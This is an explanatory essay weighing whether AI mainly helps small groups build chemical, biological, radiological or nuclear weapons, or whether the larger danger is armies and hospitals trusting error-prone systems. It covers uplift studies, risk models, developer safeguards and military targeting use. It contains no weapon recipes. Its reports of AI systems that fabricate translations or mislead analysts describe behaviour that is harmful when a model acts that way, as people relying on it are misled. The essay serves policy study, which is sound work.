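# AI and weapons of mass destruction: help for non-state actors, or too much trust in fallible systems?

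## What uplift, weapons of mass destruction and over-reliance mean

Researchers disagree about where artificial intelligence (AI) adds most to the danger of mass casualties. Some think AI could soon give terrorists, cults or lone attackers serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (the uplift view). Others think that help is unproven or overstated, and that the larger danger is armies, hospitals and other institutions trusting systems that make mistakes (the over-reliance view).

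The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Uplift" has several meanings, "weapon of mass destruction" covers weapons with enormously different effects, and it is easy to assume that because a model can describe something, a person could now do it. The debate is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that handle many kinds of task, but it also includes specialised tools for biology and chemistry.

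### Which weapons, and in whose hands

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are abbreviated as CBRN. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons spread disease or use toxins from living things. Radiological weapons do harm through radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. "Weapons of mass destruction" is a looser term for roughly the same group. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study that drew on surveys and interviews with weapons specialists, uses it for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but not radiological ones.

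Only some CBRN weapons could cause mass casualties, and researchers set different thresholds for what counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers only scenarios with at least 100 casualties. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a risk model from the non-profit GovAI, covers only epidemics that cause at least 10,000 deaths. A poisoning that kills three people may well count as a chemical attack, but it falls far below both thresholds.

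A non-state actor is an individual or group that acts without a government. Righetti's classification starts with one to five people who have at most an undergraduate degree and a basic set-up at home. It also includes better-resourced groups, with tens of relevant PhDs and budgets of up to $100 million. Whether AI could help a terrorist therefore depends on which kind of actor is meant.

### Uplift and its baseline

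Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the best resources available without it. Those other resources are the baseline, which is usually the internet without AI and sometimes an older or freely available model. For example, a chatbot's clear explanation of a laboratory procedure may look alarming, but if a patient reader could have pieced it together from textbooks and a search engine in an afternoon, the chatbot has saved only that afternoon, and the uplift may be small.

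An uplift study therefore compares people who have the AI with people who have only the baseline. A test that only checks whether a model can produce harmful information does not measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses a similar standard, the advantage a determined user gains over public documents, search engines and ordinary software.

Once an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is public, it becomes part of the baseline of resources that everybody already has. A new model might then add a lot over a search engine but very little over the open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the term marginal risk for the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Comparing a new model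 with the internet alone shows how much difference AI as a whole has made, while comparing it with the best open-weight model shows what one more release would change. People who disagree about uplift often cite figures from different comparisons, and both figures can be correct.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of "uplift" by leading organisations. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserves the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI rarely uses it, and then for improvement from one version of a model to the next. The guidelines recommend that every claim of uplift specify the people, the task, their access to AI, the outcome measured, the size of the effect, the comparison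 and the period.

### Novices, experts and intent

Helping novices do what they could not do before is different from extending what experts can do. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and "raising the ceiling" for skilled or well-resourced actors, but under the broader definition both are uplift. Novice uplift increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while expert uplift could make the worst attack worse. According to Bengio and colleagues, specialists have not settled whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

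Warnings often conflate AI's ability to do expert work with its ability to help novices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. Designing a pathogen is expert work, but the claim that misuse requires less expertise is about novices and needs evidence about them.

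A "novice" may have some scientific training. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant science and excluded people whose knowledge went beyond an unfinished degree or its equivalent. For the nuclear part, they set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. Results from such a group may not apply to complete beginners or trained microbiologists.

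AI developers build these ideas into capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such threshold, which a model reaches when its expert-level, interactive instruction gives "material uplift" beyond public tools and would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Gupta and colleagues take "material" to mean that the effect is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Other companies use vaguer wording. OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, and Anthropic refers to models that "significantly help". A company may also add safeguards because it cannot show that a model is below the threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that several developers no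 longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, which is a weaker claim than saying their models have crossed the threshold.

All of this concerns capability, or what a person could do. A threat also requires intent, or what a person chooses to do, and Bajema and Zarka complain that writing on AI and biological weapons tends to blur the two. Someone who wants to kill may prefer guns or explosives, which are easier to get, use and control. Greater capability may tempt a few people who would otherwise not have tried, but a trial that measures skill cannot show how many.

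### Five stages and one multiplication

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into five stages. Research and development supplies the knowledge. Acquisition brings in materials, equipment and premises. Production makes the material in the amounts needed, weaponisation turns it into a usable weapon, and delivery gets it to the target. A programme has to master all five. Other researchers divide the process differently (Gupta and colleagues count seven or eight elements, depending on the weapon), but the logic is the same.

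If each stage has its own chance of success, and the stages are independent of one another, the chance of completing the whole programme is the product:

P(success) = p(research) × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(weaponisation) × p(delivery)

In an invented example, an attempt has five stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is their product, 0.001, or one in a thousand. If AI gave perfect help with one stage, that stage's chance would rise to 1 and the others would stay the same.

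| Stage | Invented chance | Total after perfect help with this stage alone | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Acquisition | 0.2 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Production | 0.1 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Weaponisation | 0.2 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2 |

Perfect help with research would at most double the group's overall chance of success, because the group already had an even chance at that stage. Perfect help with production could multiply the overall chance by ten. In general, help with one stage can multiply the overall chance by no more than one divided by that stage's original chance. A model that answers every research question correctly may therefore add less danger than one that gives modest but real help at the hardest stage. Much of the dispute over uplift is about which stages AI helps with. Bajema and Zarka find AI strongest in digital research and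 weak in the physical stages, which depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

When AI helps with several stages, the gains multiply. If it perfected both research and production in the invented example, the total would rise twentyfold, to 0.02. Righetti makes the same point about defences, where removing more than one barrier can have a multiplicative effect. The total also can't exceed the chance of success at the least likely stage. If AI gave perfect help with everything except production, the total would be 0.1, a hundred times the starting figure, and nine attempts in ten would still fail.

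### Relative and absolute uplift

A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is a tenfold increase, but it adds only 0.9 of a percentage point. Doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 adds ten percentage points. Headline writers tend to cite the ratio and sceptics the difference, but a reader needs both, along with the starting level.

Righetti's model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could manage the rest of the operation without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Intent is therefore a separate factor from skill. Righetti then imagines a future AI that raises the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, he estimates,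 the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

The new risk is nearly seven times the starting risk, an increase of less than one percentage point. How much that increase matters also depends on how severe the harm would be. Righetti puts expected deaths at about 2,000 a year before the change and 14,000 after it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave a similar median, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The uncertainty is very large. Righetti's 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it, overlap, and several inputs rest on judgement because there have been almost no such attacks. The estimate is conditional and concerns a hypothetical system, so it does not measure the risk from any existing model.

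### What independence leaves out

Multiplying the average chances of success at each stage assumes that the stages are independent. In real programmes, skill, money and discipline help at every stage, so a group that does well at one will probably do well at the next. The averages therefore hide the competent minority of groups, who matter most. In another invented case, with only two stages, half the groups have a 0.9 chance at each stage and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true share of groups that finish is 0.41.

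Groups can also try again. Ten independent attempts at a stage with a 0.1 chance of success give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But each attempt takes time and money and gives the police another chance to catch the group, and many people give up early. The stages can also affect one another. A fault in production may go unnoticed until delivery, and help at one stage may change the odds at another, for instance if a shorter programme is harder to detect. The formula can still show which barriers matter most under stated assumptions, but its output should not be treated as a forecast.

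### Over-reliance and automation bias

The other view starts from reliability, which is how consistently a system gives correct results in the conditions where people use it. Over-reliance means acting on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, often leads to over-reliance.

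A driver's navigation app, which has hardly ever been wrong, directs her towards a bridge. She passes a "bridge closed" sign, decides that it must be old, and drives on. Preferring the app to the sign is automation bias. Driving on is over-reliance, because the app's good record comes from ordinary days and is weak evidence about a road that closed this morning. A delivery company that orders its drivers to follow the app without exception builds over-reliance into its rules, even if no individual driver trusts the app too much. Heavy use alone does not prove over-reliance, and ignoring the app is also a mistake if its information about the roads is better than the driver's.

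The driver loses twenty minutes, but the same over-reliance could lead to deaths in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill people or cause severe damage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* links over-reliance to overestimates of what AI can do, and warns that underestimates lead to complacency and too little investment in safety.

### Two claims that can both be true

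Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunction as separate categories of risk, but one does not rule out the other. A chatbot could help an attacker and also mislead a doctor. Bajema and Zarka doubt that AI has revolutionised how weapons are made, but warn that AI in the early-warning and targeting systems of nuclear-armed states could raise the risk of escalation or miscalculation in a crisis.

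Doubts about uplift and fears of over-reliance are separate, and neither establishes the other. An error-prone system can give grounds for both, since it makes a poor tutor for an attacker who cannot spot its errors and a dangerous adviser for an institution that has stopped checking. But a system may be good at the tasks that would help a novice and bad at the ones an army gives it. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, while an institution must be right nearly every time. A trial in which novices gain nothing from AI therefore does not show that hospitals trust it too much.

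The two views compete for attention and money. Bajema and Zarka argue that governments with limited resources may focus so heavily on AI and biology that they neglect comparable nuclear and chemical dangers.

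## The case that AI could help small groups build such weapons

People who hold the uplift view think AI and biology deserve the attention they get. They argue that some people want to kill on a mass scale but most of them lack the expertise, and that experts rarely want to do it. AI can supply the missing expertise by guiding someone through the work and helping when it goes wrong. The models are improving quickly, and anyone can download some of them. A single successful attack could kill so many people that even a small chance of one justifies acting now.

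Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He concentrates on biology because of its destructive potential and because it is hard to defend against. He adds that much of the argument also applies to chemical and nuclear weapons, but does not work it out for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the same danger as a national security problem, alongside cyberattacks and rivalry between states.

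### Who would want to

Amodei expects that someone will eventually want to kill as many people as possible. He cites Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters; and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent in these attacks, and Amodei thinks this is because they could not make or obtain one.

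Sceptics think that terrorists' own choices also played a part. Righetti collected their reasons when he interviewed specialists for his risk model. Most terrorists want attention for a cause rather than as many deaths as possible, and a bomb gets attention with much less trouble. An epidemic could also kill the attackers' own people, and al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. COVID-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. But some doomsday cults and extreme environmentalists hold beliefs that an epidemic would serve, and a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about.

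Amodei calls a version of this doubt "the best objection" to his position. The objection is that violent people may not use a model even if it could help them. The work takes months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience. The weapon could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection", since ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers can be very patient and motives change. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. He thinks killers were copying one another, because no new technology explains the shift.

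The example of changing fashions in murder supports both sides of the argument. If attackers mostly copy earlier attackers, a method that nobody has used successfully may go unused for a long time, then spread quickly after one success. Amodei himself would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. He also argues that a very rare motive "only has to materialize once", which is a good reason to care about a rare event but doesn't make it more likely.

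### Skill and motive in different people

The uplift view's most distinctive claim is that the world has been safe partly because skill and malice seldom occur in the same person. Amodei suggests that someone able to cause a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. He fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability and so "break the correlation between ability and motive".

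A hypothetical example shows how much AI could raise the risk. In a country of ten million adults, 1,000 have the skill to make a biological weapon and 100 want to kill on a mass scale. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If skilled people are less murderous than average, it is lower. If AI then gave the skill to one adult in ten, the expected number with both would rise to ten, at least a thousandfold increase, without any change in people's motives.

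One difficulty is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei answers that a high barrier would produce this pattern, since only able people get past it. He predicts that if AI removed the barrier, less able people would begin to attack, as they already do in school shootings. His answer covers only attackers who succeeded, so if people whose plots failed early were also well educated, that would need another explanation.

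Amodei's view conflicts more sharply with that of Righetti, who assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an epidemic attack in a given year. Several of Righetti's interviewees thought that biologists would be more aware of the option, and that people try things more readily when they expect to succeed. The two positions are compatible if Amodei is describing the wish to kill and Righetti the decision to try, since skilled people may have the wish less often but be more likely to act on it. If so, AI that improves a novice's chances may also make more novices try, in which case a model that holds motive fixed would understate the danger.

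### Help while the work is going wrong

Supporters of the uplift view worry less about individual facts than about continuing guidance, such as advice on what to change after a failed experiment, which a textbook cannot give. Amodei compares this guidance to a technical support agent talking a customer through a computer problem, except that the conversation would last weeks or months. Righetti notes that existing models can often work out what went wrong from a picture of a laboratory result. He imagines later systems that watch through a camera and correct the user's technique in real time.

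Sceptics first objected, in 2023, that all the information was already on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true of certain key steps or of practical know-how. They then objected that models could offer theory but couldn't help with the whole process. In reply, he cites Anthropic's own mid-2025 measurements, which suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He believes models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no specific training in biology, through the entire process.

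A company's measurements of its own product deserve some caution, and this figure covers only part of the process. Independent trials with novices are a better test of the claim.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that some advanced systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on virology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Whether good answers lead to good laboratory work depends on how much of the skill is tacit. Righetti's interviewees disagreed strongly. Some recalled that new students need months to carry out procedures, even under supervision. Others replied that many claims about tacit knowledge come from cases in the 1980s and 1990s, and that procedures have since become simpler. They also pointed to an exercise in which AI systems did well on questions that virologists had written and expected outsiders to find obscure.

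Specialists at one end of this range thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known pathogen outside their own field, while those at the other end thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. A chatbot would add little in either case, because it cannot replace hands-on practice if that is indispensable and is unnecessary if online courses are enough. The case for uplift therefore depends on the work being too hard for most people today but teachable through conversation.

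### Rapid progress and open models

Amodei thinks most sceptics underestimate how fast the technology is improving. An objection that was correct about one year's models may be wrong about the next year's, and by then the newer models are in use. The argument's weakness is that test scores can rise without an equal rise in what users can do in a laboratory. Rapidly rising scores are a reason to repeat the laboratory trials often, but they cannot replace the trials' results.

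Developers can add safeguards as their models improve. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Nothing required companies to keep such classifiers when he wrote, and he worries that competitors will do without them to save money. Open-weight models are harder to protect, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's computer. Hendrycks and colleagues list open-weight and unsecured AI among the factors that make misuse by non-state actors more likely.

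Some people reply that open access also helps defenders, who could use the same models to develop vaccines and treatments. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that biology favours the attacker, because a pathogen copies itself, cures take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. They propose sharing technology widely if it favours defence, and limiting its spread if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. Amodei agrees that attackers have the advantage, because defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that current models give attackers much help.

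Another reply is that society can block attacks at other points. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences. Amodei supports making these checks compulsory, but he cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. He regards screening as an addition to safeguards on AI, not a substitute for them. The same finding suggests that better screening might reduce the risk from attackers whether or not they use AI.

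### From a test result to a yearly risk

A company's finding that its AI model helps more novices make a virus in a laboratory does not establish how likely an attack is. Righetti built a model to estimate that likelihood from such findings for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic with a virus they have made themselves.

He starts by defining two test results. In one trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus within three months by ten percentage points. In the other, graduates with AI write an attack plan in two weeks that judges rate at seven out of nine. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. He then calculates what would follow if a future system produced both results and nobody added safeguards.

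Righetti next extrapolates from American data to estimate how many people worldwide have the relevant education and enough money for equipment, and divides them into biologists with laboratory doctorates, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. The biologists are the most capable group and by far the smallest.

To estimate laboratory success, he first asks how long people would keep trying. Studies of past plots and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters suggest that about half give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. In the typical survey answer, a graduate had a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist. To raise the total much, AI would have to help people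 succeed within three to six months, before most quit.

Righetti then estimates how many of those who succeed in the laboratory would also manage the rest of the operation. He raises the odds for these people because skill tends to carry over from one stage to the next. (His tables use 26% for the two less trained groups, although he mentions 50% in the text.) He puts the chance that a release causes an epidemic at about 20%, because there might be no suitable known virus, the attacker might choose badly, or the outbreak might die out.

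The table gives his central estimates before and after the AI advance, separated by an arrow. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| Input | Biologists with doctorates | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Of these, could manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
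| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

Adding the last row gives just under eight attacks per 1,000 years before the advance and about 56 after it. If a fifth of these attacks cause epidemics, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.15% to 1.1%. Righetti's published figure for after the advance is slightly lower, about 1.0%, because he runs simulations across each input's full range instead of multiplying the central values.

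The table also quantifies the claim about skill and motive. Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the attacks before the advance but only about a fifth afterwards, because so many other people have become capable.

A laboratory trial that found AI raised the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11% would directly support only about a third of the increase. That gain alone would put the yearly chance of an epidemic at about 0.5%. Assumed gains for biologists and for people without science degrees bring it to about 0.7%, and an assumed doubling of willingness outside the biologists' group brings it to 1.1%. These added assumptions are plausible, but the trial would not measure them. The six specialists who reviewed the model expected the help to spread less widely, with a median estimate of 350,000 capable people after the advance, compared with Righetti's 981,000.

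### The number of people who would try

Specialists disagree about laboratory success, but better trials could narrow that disagreement. Willingness to attack is harder to settle. Righetti lists it among the inputs with the weakest evidence, and he tried several comparisons to estimate it. He thought about two past cases in thirty years involved graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, which suggests about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Plots against American presidents suggested 0.1 per million people. Some survey answers for graduates reached 100 per million, which he thought was unreasonably high and perhaps the result of misreading the question.

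He settled on 0.03 for graduates, with a hundredfold range from 0.003 to 0.3. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an error in this estimate changes that group's contribution to the risk by the same factor. If the true rates for every group were a tenth of his central estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic after the AI advance would be about 0.1%, lower than his estimate of the risk before the advance.

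Public records may also miss many cases. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year, at least thirty times as many. Police do not have to report every plot they stop, and governments may hold better figures in secret. But a high rate for a familiar toxin does not necessarily mean a high rate for epidemics, which are harder to cause and impossible to aim.

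Expected deaths rise most when capability and willingness increase together. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to one per million, they stayed below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above 100,000. Sceptics who think few people would ever try are therefore disputing one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

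### Small chances of enormous losses

The last part of the argument is about severity. Amodei expects that a major biological attack could kill millions of people, and he thinks the danger deserves serious treatment even if it seems unlikely. This reasoning weighs the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Righetti cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt for the view that a deliberate epidemic could be as harmful as a natural one. In Righetti's example, an extra 0.5% yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people amounts to 1,500 expected deaths a year, although nobody would die in most years and the deaths would all come in a rare catastrophe.

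Small yearly chances also add up. At 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in a decade is about 1.5%, rising to almost 10% at 1% a year.

The average death toll depends heavily on the worst cases. In most of the sources that Righetti compared, the average epidemic killed between 1 million and 4.5 million people. When he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Hendrycks et al. and Amodei also mention mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune defences might fail to stop. Amodei says that only AI far more capable than today's could greatly speed up their creation, so they add to the case for preparing but are little evidence of risk from existing models.

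Expected loss depends on a disaster's probability as well as its size, so if the probability is estimated honestly, an enormous imagined disaster does not automatically justify extreme measures. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths a year, which would not outrank many ordinary dangers. The argument therefore depends on the disputed probability, and someone who rejects Righetti's estimate of willingness can reject much of his estimated loss.

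Even a serious risk does not justify every response. A costly measure that removes little of the risk may be worse than a cheap one aimed at natural pandemics, which also kill millions. Amodei warns that overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead towards a surveillance state, and he wants governments to begin by requiring AI companies to disclose more about their models and tests. Righetti judges the risk before any AI advance to be well below other public health priorities, but thinks the risk after such an advance would call for targeted safeguards.

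The news site Quartz described Amodei's essay as partly a "positioning statement" for a company that sells the technology he warns about. Readers can judge the essay's logic without trusting him, but the commercial motive matters more for the claim that models may double or triple an attacker's chances, because that figure comes from Anthropic's own tests.

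## The case that the main danger is trusting fallible systems

People who hold the over-reliance view object that tests like Anthropic's measure what a model could do for a terrorist, not whether an army or a hospital can depend on it, which they think is the more urgent problem. They argue that generative models, which produce text, images or code, make errors that are hard to predict or limit, and that institutions already use these models where errors kill. They also argue that the people who should catch the errors often miss them, and that attention to hypothetical CBRN weapons draws scrutiny away from the ways institutions already use AI.

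Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made the fullest case with her co-authors. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a fixation on CBRN weapons has hidden what armed forces already do with AI. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies are replacing engineering safety standards with weaker ones. An army may trust unreliable software for reasons unrelated to terrorism, so the claim that the focus on CBRN weapons has reduced scrutiny of military AI needs separate evidence.

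### What safety engineers ask for

AI companies often use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and West use the word in its older engineering sense of preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings. Under that standard, a developer must show that a system is safe for a defined use before anyone relies on it, even if nobody has proved it dangerous.

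The process starts with a decision about how much risk the public will accept. Engineers then work out how the system could fail in its intended use and what harm would follow. Finally, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment.

Khlaaf and West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, a level he compared to the routine risks of living. He thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now do both.

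They also object to claims that an AI system is safe in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a chatbot may be good enough to draft a memo but unfit to translate an intercepted phone call. A high score on a broad set of puzzles doesn't show whether it is fit for either task.

Engineers express some thresholds as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. The table gives the limits that Khlaaf and West list. The last column adds a calculation of how many trials in a row would have to succeed before an engineer could be 95% confident of meeting the loosest limit at that level.

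| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The trials count only if they resemble the conditions of real use. Designing such trials is manageable for a valve, which can stick in a limited number of ways, but much harder for a model that accepts any sentence.

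### Errors that are hard to limit

Khlaaf and West describe AI failures as "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human ones. A weak human interpreter usually hesitates, and colleagues learn which dialects not to give him. A model may translate nine messages perfectly and then produce an equally fluent but fabricated translation of the tenth.

In a 2026 statement for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says such inventions are inherent to models that work by probability, and that these models are often only about 50% accurate. She doesn't say which tasks the figure covers, and accuracy varies so much between tasks that a single figure means little.

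She and her co-authors also claim that the neural networks behind these models can't solve tasks outside the range of their training data, which would be a serious defect in war. That absolute claim is hard to reconcile with recent models, which solve many problems that are new to them. But the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that nobody can tell beforehand which unfamiliar cases a model will get wrong.

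Faults can also survive testing. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had been drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Chatbot buyers have the same problem as Epic's customers, because the seller's accuracy figure comes from conditions unlike their own.

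In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started with a database of over 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a product sold as AI or data-driven caused harm because the technology failed. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had design faults, broke down in real conditions or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. In Michigan, an algorithm falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. One of the accused went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him.

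The AI failures collected by Raji and colleagues show that institutions buy and keep systems that don't work. New York's transport authority, for example, went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Because Raji and colleagues selected cases of failure, their collection can't show how often AI fails. It also predates ChatGPT.

Errors can also build up when one system's output feeds another, as Khlaaf and West warn about military software. Suppose one program translates a message, another identifies the speaker and a third estimates how many civilians are nearby. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. Each further program that can make mistakes lowers that figure, just as each further step that can fail lowers a terrorist's chance of completing a weapons programme.

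### Where errors already kill

Khlaaf and colleagues contrast CBRN weapons with intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, the military work of watching people and finding targets. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems Israel used in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots), but treat them as a precedent. Much of their evidence in 2024 on the use of foundation models in targeting came from proposals and sales material, including a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public information.

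There is now stronger evidence that militaries rely on AI systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that American commanders used Claude to help generate and rank targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that a Pentagon strategy requires adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. That leaves little time to write the kind of safety case Khlaaf and West describe.

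The premise is weaker outside the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute the slow spread to safety concerns and to regulators such as the US medical device regulator. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their evidence doesn't apply to the uses that worry Khlaaf most.

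A mistaken strike or a missed diagnosis also does far less harm than a pandemic. Critics who compare over-reliance with weapons of mass destruction have to explain how an error could kill on that scale, and they usually point to escalation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, fears that AI mistakes could set off a series of reprisals and, in the worst case, nuclear war. Such an escalation would involve several uncertain steps, as a terrorist's weapons programme does.

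Small errors can add up to many deaths. Khlaaf and West distinguish societal risk, the probability of an event with many fatalities, from individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying. A software fault that kills 1,000 scattered patients every year has the same expected toll as a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, but someone who cares mainly about societal risk will put the attack first. Khlaaf and West think democracies should decide in public how to balance the two kinds of risk.

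### A person who checks

Institutions usually answer that a person makes the final decision. Khlaaf replies that automation bias makes this person a poor safeguard. She therefore sees little practical difference between software that recommends targets and a weapon that chooses them itself. She argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets.

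Her conclusion follows only if human reviewers catch very few errors. If they caught nine in ten, a model unfit to act alone might be acceptable as an adviser. How many they catch depends on their time, training and access to other evidence. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* (2026) reports a more cautious claim from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, whose analysis warns that commanders "may become too willing to defer" to algorithms.

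In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying components for nuclear weapons, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The Western Journal is a partisan outlet, though it attributes the account to the US Department of War. It also quotes a defence specialist who says, based on public reports, that an analyst seems to have used a chatbot to help write the report. Some check apparently stopped the boarding, but only after the false report had come close to starting an operation against a nuclear-armed state.

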